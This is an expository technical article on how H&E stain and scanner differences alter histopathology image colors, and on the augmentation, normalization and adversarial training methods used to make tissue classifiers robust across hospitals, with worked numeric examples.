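# Stain-Color Perturbation and the Robustness of Histopathology Classifiers

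## How tissue stains become image colors, and why they differ between hospitals

Histopathology is the study of disease in tissue under a microscope, and cancer diagnosis depends on it almost everywhere. A technician fixes the tissue in preservative, embeds it in wax, cuts a section a few micrometers thick and lays it on a glass slide. The unstained section is nearly transparent, so the laboratory dyes it, usually with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colors most other structures, such as cytoplasm, connective tissue and muscle, shades of pink.

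A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope objective to produce a whole-slide image. In *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026) report that the raw data takes up to 48 megabytes per square millimeter of tissue at 40× magnification. A typical section covers hundreds of square millimeters, so scanners usually save a compressed pyramid of several resolutions, each cut into tiles.

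An image of that size is too large for an ordinary neural network to process whole, so classifiers work on small patches. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, used patches of 128 by 128 pixels. At 0.25 micrometers per pixel, each patch covers a square of tissue 32 micrometers wide, enough for a handful of cells. The labels come from experts' outlines of the tumor on the slide. Tellez and colleagues obtained 300,000 patches this way from ten lymph-node slides from one Dutch hospital, and used four of the slides for training. But all the patches from a slide share one staining run and one scan, so even a huge set of patches can vary very little in color. Classifiers trained on one laboratory's images often do worse on another's.

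### The Beer-Lambert model

Each unit of dye absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so brightness falls off exponentially with the amount of dye. For a single pixel, the Beer-Lambert law reads

I = I₀ exp(−Wh)

I holds the pixel's three brightness values, for red, green and blue. I₀ is the brightness where no tissue blocks the light, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. The two numbers in h are the stain concentrations, the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that pixel. W is the 3×2 stain matrix. Each column, called a stain vector, gives the relative strength with which one dye absorbs red, green and blue. The exponential applies to each color channel separately.

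Taking logarithms gives −ln(I/I₀) = Wh. The left-hand side is the optical density, which is convenient because the dyes' contributions to it add up.

Take the stain vectors that Ruifrok and Johnston (2001), in *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*, published: H = (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) and E = (0.07, 0.99, 0.11). Suppose a pixel has a hematoxylin concentration of 0.8 and an eosin concentration of 0.5. Its optical densities are

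- red: 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.555
- green: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 1.055
- blue: 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.287

and 255 times exp(−0.555), exp(−1.055) and exp(−0.287) gives a color of about (146, 89, 191), a medium purple. If another laboratory leaves its slides in hematoxylin for longer and the concentration rises by a quarter, to 1.0, the same spot of tissue comes out at (129, 77, 181). Nothing about the patient has changed.

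Ruifrok and Johnston define optical density with base-10 logarithms, as do many later papers, but the exponential form above requires natural logarithms. In base 10, the same two concentrations would give (71, 22, 132), a far darker pixel. Concentrations from two papers can differ by a factor of 2.3 just because the papers use different bases.

### Recovering the dyes from an image

Color deconvolution reverses the calculation, recovering the amount of each dye from the color. Ruifrok and Johnston measured each dye's vector on slides stained with only that dye, scaled the vectors to length one, and inverted the resulting matrix. Their example includes a third dye, DAB, a brown dye that laboratories use to mark specific proteins. The inverse matrix gives the amount of hematoxylin as 1.88 times the red density, minus 0.07 times the green, minus 0.60 times the blue, which is 0.80 for the purple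 pixel. The other two rows give 0.49 for eosin and 0.01 for DAB, which are correct up to rounding. With only two dyes, there are three equations for two unknowns, and a least-squares fit gives the amounts.

The method held up well when Ruifrok and Johnston stained, washed and restained the same sections. Adding the other two dyes barely changed the reading for the brown one. Two of their other observations matter for anyone who wants to vary the dyes mathematically. First, the hematoxylin reading fell with repeated eosin treatment, whether the treatment added eosin or removed it. They concluded that the water-based baths were washing hematoxylin out of the tissue, so the dyes are not entirely independent in the laboratory, although the formula treats them as if they were. Second, where the brown stain was extremely dark, the calculation found hematoxylin that may not have been there, because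 the logarithm is unreliable when a channel is close to black. This false signal could account for 65% of the hematoxylin reading on average.

A fixed matrix also presumes that every laboratory's hematoxylin has the same color. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*, dropped that assumption and estimated the vectors from each image. Their reasoning is geometric. A pixel cannot contain a negative amount of dye, so in optical-density space every pixel must lie between the two stain vectors, and the vectors must lie at the edges of the cloud of pixels. The algorithm goes as follows:

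1. Convert the image to optical density and discard nearly unstained pixels (density below 0.15).
2. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a cloud of points, to find the plane that best holds the pixels.
3. Project the pixels onto that plane and compute each one's angle within it.
4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles as the two stain vectors. Percentiles are safer than the extremes, which a few noisy pixels could set.

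The vectors estimated from twelve H&E slides were similar but not identical, and all differed from the standard set that the team had picked by hand as a compromise.

This method's weakness is that the edges of the cloud depend on what is in the image. A patch with very few nuclei has no nearly pure hematoxylin pixels, so the percentile lands on something else. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, warn that blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment can also distort the estimate. A stain vector depends on the procedure used to estimate it as well as on the dye. Ruifrok and Johnston's two vectors are about 39 degrees apart, whereas Schoenpflug and colleagues found angles between 5 and 24 degrees using a Macenko-style estimate on colorectal cancer slides.

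### What changes between hospitals

Some causes of color variation act mainly on h, the amount of dye. One is simply time in the bath. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, stained a polymer film that takes up dye much as tissue does, and uptake rose in a straight line with staining time, from 15 seconds to six minutes. Laboratories set these times themselves. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026) lists the taste of individual pathologists among the likely causes of variation, next to the aging of pre-diluted reagents. Even a fixed protocol drifts: three staining machines of the same model, running the same program in one laboratory, each varied by 23 to 30% over five days. (That is on the film, which takes up dye less evenly than tissue does, so the figure for tissue may well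 be lower.)

Section thickness also changes h, because light passing through twice as much tissue meets twice as much dye. Laboratories in Japan generally aim for 3 to 4 micrometers and those in the United States for 4 to 5, according to *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* (Inoue and Yagi, 2020). In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of thickness by cutting thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometers, staining all the sections in one batch and scanning them on one machine. The thicker sections were darker, as the formula predicts. They were also blurrier, and at 10 micrometers several layers of nuclei overlapped, but changing h reproduces neither the blur nor the overlap.

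The stain matrix W varies too. Macenko and colleagues say it depends on the dye's manufacturer, its storage and how the laboratory applies it. Hematoxylin also comes in several recipes, such as Mayer's, Harris's and Gill's. In *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) stained near-identical sections in 13 ways, with hematoxylin times from half a minute to about 24 hours (the overnight baths were deliberate extremes). In *Staining normalization in histopathology* (2025), 66 laboratories stained sections from the same tissue blocks while the other influences on color stayed constant, which isolates the laboratory's contribution more directly.

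The scanner also affects W, and can account for a good part of what a program reports as stain. A dye absorbs a whole spectrum of light, and its three-number vector summarizes that spectrum as recorded with a particular lamp and sensor. *Computational pathology for musculoskeletal conditions using machine learning* lists differences between scanners in the type of bulb or LED, the lenses and mirrors in the light path, and the detector. Schoenpflug and colleagues found that the angle between the two dyes' vectors depended more on the staining protocol, while the measured stain intensity varied slightly more between scanners.

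The scanner's software also changes the colors, and Inoue and Yagi note that every vendor applies its own private color calibration. Ruifrok and Johnston's formula assumes a camera whose readings are proportional to light, and they checked that theirs was, to within 2%. A plain brightness curve (a power law, or "gamma") does little harm, since it only multiplies every optical density by a constant. Color correction that mixes the channels makes the formula inexact, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a scanner makes its reds more vivid by replacing red with 1.4 × red − 0.4 × green. The purple pixel's red density drops from 0.555 to 0.409. A pixel with twice as much of both dyes should then have a density of 0.818, but it has 0.885. The mismatch is small, about 8%, but changing W and h cannot remove it, because no single stain matrix fits both pixels.

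Other scanner differences have nothing to do with dye at all. The seven slide scanners in Ochi and colleagues' collection record between 0.220 and 0.262 micrometers per pixel, so a nucleus 8 micrometers across is about 36 pixels wide on one machine and 31 on another. Objectives with a higher numerical aperture, meaning that they gather light over a wider angle, capture finer texture inside the nucleus but go out of focus more easily, as *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* explains. Matching the resolution does not remove the difference. In *Standardizing HER2 immunohistochemistry assessment*, one scanner's images still looked sharper and had better contrast after downscaling to the other's pixel size, and calibration with a color chart left errors in the brightest and darkest pixels. Noise varies as well: *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*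 describes one of three scanners as fairly neutral in color but noisier in the background. (Both of these studies concern a protein stain, though the optics are the same for H&E.)

Ji and colleagues tested the effect of compression by training tumor-outlining networks on uncompressed images of lung cancer and running them on compressed copies. Compressing the files to a tenth of their size barely changed the results. At a fifteenth of the original size, the overlap between one network's outlines and the pathologists' fell from 0.82 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while another network's fell only about half as much. Compression also distorts the dye calculation. The guide to the University of Birmingham's *Colour Deconvolution 2*, a widely available program for this calculation, advises against using files in lossy formats such as JPEG, although many slide archives consist almost entirely of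 such files.

### Measuring and training a classifier

Studies in this literature often report three scores: accuracy, F1 and AUC. Accuracy is the share of patches or slides that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 5% of patches contain tumor, a classifier that labels every patch healthy is 95% accurate. F1 measures performance only on the class of interest. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of tumors found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, so the all-healthy classifier scores zero. The Dice coefficient, the overlap score in the compression experiment, is F1 computed over pixels. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen tumor case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing,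 and 1 is perfect ranking.

AUC can miss errors caused by color differences. If a new scanner raises every case's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a hospital that labels every case scoring above 0.5 a tumor will get more false positives. Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own tests.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimize the average loss on the training images. The loss, L, grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Low training loss suggests good performance on new images only if they come from the same source as the training images. A difference between the two sources is called distribution shift, and the standard example is an unseen hospital, one that contributed no training images.

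Adversarial training replaces the average case with a bad one:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ within the budget of L(f(T(x, δ)), y) ]

x is a patch, y is its correct label and f is the network. T changes the patch according to adjustable numbers δ, and the budget limits how far those numbers may move. In the classic version, δ is a faint pattern added to the pixels, but for stains it alters the dyes. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) tilts the two stain vectors and rescales the two concentrations, then rebuilds the patch with the Beer-Lambert formula.

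Trying every δ would take too long, so the usual method is to take projected gradient steps. The program computes how a small change in each entry of δ would affect the loss, moves δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and, if δ is now outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest permitted value. Hong repeats this five times for each batch, which is enough to find a bad recoloring but not necessarily the worst one. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the recolored patches, and the search starts again on the next batch.

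"Adversarial" has two other meanings in the same papers. In domain-adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict which hospital an image came from using the classifier's internal features, and the classifier learns features that make this prediction fail. This method doesn't recolor the images. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Pathology researchers use it mostly to convert slides from one laboratory's colors to another's. Hong's procedure is different from both, so "worst-case stain training" is a clearer name for it.

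Hong argues that a model trained on the hardest stain within a realistic range should work at any hospital whose stain falls inside that range. This is plausible, but it treats the difference between hospitals as only a difference in stain. The method's perturbation family, meaning the set of images its formula can produce as its parameters vary, is very small. It has six parameters, since each of the two dyes has one scale factor and a unit-length stain vector that can tilt in two directions, while a patch of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. The family does not include changes in blur, noise, compression, pixel size or channel-mixing software.

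Robustness to a mathematically defined family of stain changes might still carry over to the real differences between laboratories and scanners, even though these lie partly outside that family. Tellez and colleagues suggest that most of the signal in H&E images lies in shape and structure and that color is largely redundant. If so, a network that has stopped relying on exact colors may also cope with color changes that no stain formula produces. But if the network relies more on fine texture instead, its performance could suffer more when a scanner blurs that texture.

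## Methods that vary or standardize stain color

Stain augmentation and stain normalization are opposite ways to help a classifier work on slides from other laboratories. Augmentation randomly changes the stain color of each training image, so the network learns from the same tissue in many colors. Normalization converts every image to one reference appearance. Augmentation is used only during training, and the finished classifier receives images as the scanner produced them. Normalization must also run on every new slide, so any errors it makes are passed to the classifier.

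### HED jitter

The best-known augmentation for H&E images is HED jitter, which takes its name from hematoxylin, eosin and DAB. Tellez and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, introduced it for a detector of dividing cells that they trained on slides from one center and wanted to use on slides from others. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give the procedure in compact form:

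1. Convert each pixel x to dye amounts: S = −log(x + e)M⁻¹.
2. For each dye, draw a factor a uniformly from [1 − s, 1 + s] and a shift b from [−s, s].
3. Convert back: return exp(−(aS + b)M), less the constant e, and clip any value outside the valid brightness range.

Here x holds the three brightness values as fractions of full white. The rows of M are Ruifrok and Johnston's three stain vectors, so M is the transpose of the stain matrix W with a row added for DAB. The constant e, about a millionth, keeps the program from taking the logarithm of zero. Every pixel in a patch gets the same a and b, so outlines don't move.

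The purple pixel from before has 0.8 of hematoxylin and 0.5 of eosin. If a is 1.2 for hematoxylin and nothing else changes, the hematoxylin rises to 0.96, the optical densities become 0.659, 1.167 and 0.333, and the color changes from (146, 89, 191) to about (132, 79, 183).

The factor a has a physical meaning, since a longer bath or a thicker section also multiplies the amount of dye. The shift b, however, adds the same amount of dye everywhere, even to bare glass. A hematoxylin shift of 0.2 turns a white background pale lavender, (224, 222, 241). A shift of −0.2 leaves the glass white because of the clipping, but it also erases pure hematoxylin staining weaker than 0.2. H&E slides contain no DAB, so a positive shift in the third channel tints the whole patch with a brown dye that the laboratory never used. The effect of b, unlike that of a, also depends on the base of the logarithm. A program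 that works in base 10 makes the same b about 2.3 times as strong.

The 2018 paper used s = 0.05. In their later comparison of methods, Tellez and colleagues called this setting "light" and added a "strong" one, s = 0.2, after tuning the ranges by eye. A 5% change in dye is small next to the 23 to 30% by which single staining machines varied on Dunn and colleagues' polymer film. But Tellez and colleagues applied the light setting on top of random brightness changes of up to 35% and contrast changes of up to 50%, so the total color variation was larger. Dimming the purple pixel by 35% gives (95, 58, 124), while the light setting's largest hematoxylin increase gives only (138, 83, 186). The dimming adds 0.43 to the optical density of each of the three channels, as a gray dye would. So for a network trained with "HED-light", most of the color variation may have come from the brightness and contrast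 changes rather than from the dye changes.

The same package includes blur, which is relevant to differences between scanners, but the published width is at most 0.1 pixels, too narrow to change the image visibly. The 2018 version used widths of up to 2 pixels.

HED jitter keeps M fixed, so it would vary only the amount of each dye, and not its color, if every laboratory's dyes matched Ruifrok and Johnston's. But a hematoxylin slightly redder than theirs is calculated as mostly hematoxylin plus a little eosin. Scaling those two parts by different factors shifts the hue of the real dye. HED jitter therefore tilts the stain vectors somewhat, although neither the tilt nor its direction is intended.

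### Jitter in hue, saturation and value

Hue-saturation-value (HSV) jitter converts a patch to HSV coordinates, shifts hue and saturation at random, and converts the patch back. Hue is the position on the color circle, saturation is the distance from gray, and value is the brightness of the strongest channel. These coordinates describe color in general and are not based on the dyes.

Tellez and colleagues again used two settings, with shifts of up to 0.1 (light) and up to 1 (strong). Hue is measured as a fraction of the color circle, so a shift of 0.1 turns the purple pixel magenta, (191, 89, 175), and half a turn makes it green, (134, 191, 89), a color that nuclei never have on an H&E slide. A hue shift also rotates every color by the same angle, so it cannot imitate a change in one staining bath that strengthens the hematoxylin and leaves the eosin as it was.

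Tellez and colleagues state that the recolored training images should include the range of colors found at the test hospitals. Nobody knows that range in advance, but strong HSV jitter, though crude, is likely to include it because it covers nearly every hue. It can also imitate some color changes that a dye formula excludes, such as hue rotation by a scanner's software. However, the network must learn to ignore color differences that no laboratory would produce, and it may then ignore some that carry information.

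### Converting every slide to one reference

Grayscale conversion is the crudest way to standardize color, because it discards color altogether. It needs no reference image, but differences in the amount of dye still appear as differences in brightness. The purple pixel becomes a gray of about 118, and the same spot after the longer hematoxylin bath becomes a darker gray of 104.

Reinhard's method, which began as a way of transferring colors between photographs, matches summary statistics. It works in a color space called LAB, whose three channels are lightness, a green-to-red axis and a blue-to-yellow axis. For each channel, the program computes the mean and standard deviation over the source image and over the reference. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *RandStainNA*, write it, a lightness l then becomes

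l′ = (d_ref / d_src)(l − m_src) + m_ref

where m is the mean and d the standard deviation, and the other two channels follow the same rule. Six numbers describe the reference completely.

The method's main weakness is that these statistics depend on the tissue as much as on the stain. Suppose the reference has a mean lightness of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, and a patch of plain muscle has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The formula darkens the muscle by 10 on average and triples its contrast, so slight unevenness in the stain starts to look like structure. Empty glass in a patch causes a similar error. *Slideflow* (Dolezal, Kochanny et al., 2023), a software library for training pathology models, offers a variant that corrects only the non-white areas.

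Macenko's method uses the dye model instead. Once it has estimated the image's stain vectors and concentrations, it finds a near-maximum concentration for each dye, usually the 99th percentile, and rebuilds the image with the reference's stain matrix:

I′ = I₀ exp(−W_ref D h)

D multiplies the amount of each dye in an image by the ratio of the reference's near-maximum amount of that dye to the image's. On a slide with 25% too much hematoxylin throughout, the hematoxylin ratio is 0.8, and the pixel that had come out at RGB (129, 77, 181) returns to (146, 89, 191).

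The same arithmetic gives wrong colors for a patch with almost no nuclei, even if the stain vectors are right. If the patch's near-maximum hematoxylin is 0.4 and the reference's is 1.6, hematoxylin is multiplied by 4, and connective tissue with a faint 0.1 ends up with 0.4. If that tissue also has 0.5 of eosin, its color changes from pink, (231, 145, 234), to a purple of about (190, 117, 215). The correction therefore introduces an artificial stain difference between this patch and its neighbors on the same slide.

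Slideflow can take the maximum from a thumbnail of the whole slide, which almost always contains some nuclei. Pen marks and anything else on the slide can then affect the calculation, so Dolezal and colleagues first remove the background and everything outside the regions a user has outlined. They advise against this option when no regions are outlined or artifact removal is poor.

Vahadane and colleagues find the stain vectors in a different way, by sparse non-negative matrix factorization. Let V hold the optical densities of all the pixels and H all their concentrations. The program looks for matrices W and H, with no negative entries, that minimize

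‖V − WH‖² + λ × (the sum of all entries of H)

while holding each stain vector at length one. The first term asks the dyes to reproduce the image. The second, weighted by λ, favors explanations that use little dye in total, which in practice means assigning most pixels mainly to one dye. That suits tissue where nuclei are blue and everything else is pink, though less so a pixel like the purple one, which really contains both. After the factorization, the method keeps the image's own concentration map, rescales it, and swaps in the reference's stain vectors. The pattern of each dye therefore survives, provided that the separation was right. With very few nuclei, the hematoxylin vector has little to fit and can settle on some other color. The search is also slow, as Li, Hu and colleagues, in *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network*, point out.

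Tellez and colleagues' comparison included a lookup-table method that works on whole slides. It detects nuclei to measure the colors of hematoxylin and eosin separately, matches their distributions to those of a reference slide, and stores the result as a table that maps old colors to new ones. The table is quick to apply, but it changes every pixel of a given color in the same way, so ink that matches the color of a nucleus gets the same new color as the nucleus. If nucleus detection fails, the table is wrong for the entire slide.

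### A network that removes recoloring

Tellez and colleagues also proposed a normalization method that needs no reference image or stain vectors. They took 500,000 unlabeled patches of breast, lymph-node, prostate and colorectal tissue from their own hospital and recolored them with full-strength jitter in hue, saturation and value (HSV), which sometimes left only shades of gray. They then trained a network to restore the originals by minimizing the squared difference between each restored patch and its original.

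A network cannot restore a gray image's color from the color that remains. Tellez and colleagues suggest that it learns which colors different structures usually have, so it makes round, dense objects blue-purple and fibers pink. When it receives images with unfamiliar colors from another hospital, it converts those colors to the closest ones from the training hospital.

The network is a version of the U-Net, which shrinks an image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Direct connections between layers of matching size carry fine spatial detail past the smallest layers, and Tellez and colleagues report no blurring in practice.

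Still, learned color associations can produce errors that a formula cannot. An unfamiliar structure may receive the color of the familiar structure it most resembles, which would be a problem if that structure was the reason for examining the slide. Training with squared error also favors an average color when two colors are equally plausible. Either problem could occur in organs absent from the 500,000 training patches.

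The methods also differ in running time. For a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels, Tellez and colleagues reported 22 minutes with the lookup table, 26 with their network, 111 with the Macenko-type method and 218 with a style-transfer network, excluding time spent reading and writing files. These times depend on the implementations at least as much as on the methods, and Slideflow has since provided GPU versions of Reinhard and Macenko.

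Most normalization methods also need someone to choose a reference. An unusual reference gives every image an unusual color. Shen and colleagues note that picking a representative one takes expert knowledge. In federated learning, where hospitals train a joint model without sharing their images, there may be no legitimate way to look for a representative reference. *Learnable color space conversion and fusion for stain normalization* makes the reference part of the network, so it is learned along with the other weights. This removes the manual choice, although the learned reference still comes from the training slides.

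### Random references and mixed stains

Normalizing images to a randomly changing reference is a form of augmentation, and Shen and colleagues built RandStainNA on this idea. The program computes the mean and standard deviation of each color channel in each training image, or in a small sample of the images. For each channel, it fits one normal distribution to the means and another to the standard deviations. Each time an image is used in training, the program draws a mean and a standard deviation for each of the three channels from these distributions and uses them as the reference in Reinhard's formula. Shen and colleagues call this reference a virtual template because no actual slide has to have those values. The program can also pick the color space at random from LAB, HSV and HED, each with its own fitted distributions.

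The method is meant to avoid the implausible colors of plain jitter by staying within the range of real slides. It only partly succeeds, because the program draws each of the six numbers independently. Shen and colleagues justify this by noting that the channels are perpendicular axes, but data on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. For example, heavily stained slides tend to be both darker and more strongly colored, so independent draws will sometimes combine the lightness of a pale slide with the color of a dark one.

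A larger limitation is that the virtual templates are based only on the training slides. If those slides all come from one hospital, the templates will cluster around that hospital's colors. HED and HSV jitter have the opposite problem because their ranges are set independently of the training slides, so they can produce colors far outside those in the slides, whether or not the colors are plausible.

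Slideflow does something similar but draws random values around a chosen reference, with a preset spread. It replaces each tile's own color with an artificial one. The option works with Reinhard's statistics or Macenko's stain vectors. With Macenko's vectors, it changes the color of each dye directly, which HED jitter does only as a side effect.

*Stain Consistency Learning* (2023) criticizes the use of a fixed stain matrix in HED jitter and in RandStainNA's HED mode. It instead uses Macenko's method to estimate a stain matrix for each training image, and fits distributions to the results. During training, it replaces an image's stain matrix with one drawn from those distributions and adjusts the mean and standard deviation of each dye's concentration to randomly drawn values. An added loss term penalizes features that depend on stain color. The resulting variation is closer to what laboratories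 produce, but its quality depends on the individual Macenko estimates.

Stain mix-up uses the colors of the hospital where the classifier will work. For a labeled image from the training hospital and an unlabeled one from the other hospital, the program computes stain matrices W₁ and W₂ with Vahadane's factorization. It then blends them,

W* = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,

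multiplies the labeled image's concentrations by a random factor (between 0.8 and 1.2 for H&E), and rebuilds the image with W*. Every blended stain lies somewhere between two real ones, so the colors are likely to be believable. But the method requires images from the other hospital during training, even if nobody has to label them. The test hospital is then no longer unseen in the sense used here, and a result with stain mix-up answers an easier question than a result with HED jitter.

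Most of these methods choose a new stain matrix from some distribution, rescale the stain concentrations, and rebuild the image. The distribution is a single point in normalization, a spread of points in augmentation, and a line between two hospitals' matrices in stain mix-up. SPIE's *Color-adjusting technique for histopathology image datasets of stained tissue* describes Stain SAN in roughly these terms. Stain SAN moves the stain matrices into a target distribution and then randomly perturbs the concentrations. Its lead researcher, Taebin Kim, regards the earlier methods as special cases of it.

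### Learned recoloring with generative networks

A formula with a few parameters can miss whatever its inventor didn't think of. Generative adversarial networks learn the variation from examples instead.

*Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) presents HistAuGAN, which uses one encoder to describe an image's content, such as the size and position of nuclei, and another to describe its appearance. A third network, the generator, builds an image from a content description, eight numbers for appearance, and a vector that identifies the hospital. Training combines several losses. Among other things, the generator must rebuild an image from its own two descriptions, recover the original after recoloring it, and produce images that another network cannot tell from real ones. Another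 loss keeps the eight appearance numbers close to a standard normal distribution.

To augment a patch, the program keeps its content, draws eight random numbers from a normal distribution, and picks a hospital. The eight numbers vary the color within that hospital's range. The vector that encodes the hospital can also mix two hospitals, for example 70% one and 30% the other, which produces an intermediate appearance.

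Training HistAuGAN therefore requires a hospital label for each training image, but not a diagnosis. Wagner and colleagues released a network trained on images from all five hospitals in Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides. As with stain mix-up, anyone who uses this network and then tests on one of those hospitals has already used the test hospital's colors.

Generative networks that recolor tiles have no mathematical guarantee of preserving tissue structure, so Wagner and colleagues asked a pathologist to compare 40 tiles before and after recoloring. The pathologist would have found it hard to tell the two versions apart in 24 cases, saw structural changes that did not affect the diagnosis in 11, and judged the recolored tile useless for diagnosis in 5. That last group is one in eight, which is a high rate if the recolored tiles keep their original labels. Shen and colleagues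 left generative networks out of their comparison because of this risk.

Wagner and colleagues also suggest that HistAuGAN captures more than color, including noise, blur and compression. If so, it would cover scanner differences that dye formulas leave out. They support this by comparing the average color-channel values of tiles from different hospitals, which became well mixed after recoloring. But averages over a whole tile contain almost no information about blur or noise, so the analysis cannot show whether HistAuGAN captures them.

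Li and colleagues object that relying on hospital labels restricts the choice of training images. Their network, G-SAN, treats all H&E stains as one continuous range and represents each as a normally distributed vector. They trained it on 348,000 patches from 573 slides covering 33 tissue sites and around 200 laboratories. They used laboratory identities to pick a varied set of slides, but these identities are not an input to the network. *ContriMix* (Nguyen, Juyal and colleagues, 2023) also presents a color augmentation method that works without hospital labels.

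G-SAN protects the tissue structure by splitting each image into scales with a Laplacian pyramid. It blurs the image, halves its size, and stores the detail that this step removed. After three rounds, a 512-pixel patch has become a 64-pixel image plus three layers of detail, from which G-SAN can rebuild the original exactly. Most of the color difference between stains is in the small image, so G-SAN does its heavy computation there and adjusts the detail layers only lightly.

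G-SAN's recoloring step closely resembles Reinhard's method, but it adjusts hundreds of features learned by the network instead of three color channels. It standardizes each feature's mean and standard deviation, which is supposed to remove the stain, and then sets new values that correspond to a randomly drawn stain vector. Because G-SAN changes the detail layers so little, it should be less likely than HistAuGAN to redraw a nucleus, but it probably won't reproduce images from a blurrier or sharper scanner well.

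### Training features that do not reveal the stain

The H&E-adversarial network changes the classifier's internal features rather than the images. It is a variant of domain-adversarial training, which normally trains the features not to reveal which hospital a slide came from. Marini, Atzori and colleagues (2022) argue in *H&E-adversarial network* that hospitals make poor categories because one hospital's slides can have several stains. Using patients as categories is no better, since many patients share the same stain.

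They replace the category with a measurement. For each training patch, Macenko's method gives the red, green and blue components of the hematoxylin and eosin vectors, six numbers in all. The network then has two outputs that share the same early layers: one predicts the tissue class and the other predicts the six numbers. The stain output learns to predict as well as it can, while the shared layers learn to lower

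classification loss − λ × stain-prediction loss

The minus sign comes from a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the stain gradient in the backward pass. The shared layers therefore learn features that help classify the tissue but don't help predict the stain, and λ controls the trade-off between these two goals.

The six numbers describe the color of each dye but not its amount, so the method does not penalize features that reveal how long the slide spent in hematoxylin. The numbers also depend on the tissue, because Macenko's estimate shifts when a patch has few nuclei. Making the features uninformative about the estimated matrix may therefore also remove some information about how many nuclei there are, which the classifier often needs. Even if this output predicts the six numbers poorly, the features may still contain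 stain information that a stronger predictor might find.

The table lists what each method changes and requires. Only HistAuGAN and stain mix-up need to know which hospital an image came from.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HED jitter | A factor and a shift for each of three dye channels | Training images only | The matrix M; sharpness |
| HSV jitter | Hue and saturation of the whole patch | Training images only | Each pixel's strongest channel value |
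| Reinhard | Mean and spread of three color channels | A reference image | The order of pixel values within each channel |
| Macenko, Vahadane | Stain vectors and the overall strength of each dye | A reference image | The estimated pattern of each dye |
| Lookup table | One color mapping per slide | A reference slide and a nucleus detector | Equal colors stay equal |
| Network that removes recoloring | Any pixel color | Unlabeled patches from the training hospital | Structure, through training only |
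| RandStainNA | Reinhard's six numbers, at random | Color statistics of the training images | Same as Reinhard in LAB |
| Random targets around a reference | Reinhard's or Macenko's targets | A reference and a preset spread | Same as the method it randomizes |
| Stain matrices drawn from a fitted distribution | Stain vectors; mean and spread of each dye | A Macenko estimate for each training image | The estimated pattern of each dye |
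| Stain mix-up | A blend of two stain matrices; one dye factor | Unlabeled images from the other hospital | The estimated pattern of each dye |
| HistAuGAN | Eight appearance numbers and a hospital vector | Images from several hospitals, with hospital labels | Structure, through training only |
| G-SAN | A random stain vector | Varied slides, unlabeled | Most fine detail |
| H&E-adversarial network | The classifier's features | A Macenko estimate for each training patch | The images themselves |

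## Theory of when recoloring helps at an unseen hospital

Tellez and colleagues write their requirement that recolored training images include the test hospitals' colors as a formal condition. Let φ_train be the distribution of colors in the original training images, φ_test the distribution at the hospitals where the classifier will run, and φ_augment the distribution after recoloring. The condition is

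φ_augment ⊇ φ_train and φ_augment ⊇ φ_test

where ⊇ means "contains". The recolored images must therefore still include the original colors as well. Their normalization network depends on the same condition, since it can be expected to correct another hospital's colors only if those colors lie within φ_augment.

### Why covering the colors is not enough

φ_test is unknown for an unseen hospital, so nobody can check the condition in advance. Having the test images isn't enough to check it either. Tellez and colleagues compared datasets by the mean and standard deviation of hue and saturation, but these statistics don't show which structures have which colors. Two hospitals can have similar statistics and still differ in the color of their nuclei.

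Even when color is the only difference between hospitals, meeting the condition does not guarantee accurate classification at the new hospital. Suppose that at the training hospital every tumor patch has 1.0 of hematoxylin and every healthy patch has 0.8, and that recoloring multiplies these amounts by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Recolored tumor patches range from 0.8 to 1.2 and healthy ones from 0.64 to 0.96. A new hospital that stains 15% more weakly has tumor patches at 0.85 and healthy ones at 0.68. Both values lie inside the recolored ranges, so the condition holds. But in training, values around 0.85 were more common among healthy patches than among tumor patches, by 5 to 4, so a network that used only hematoxylin would classify every tumor patch at the new hospital as healthy.

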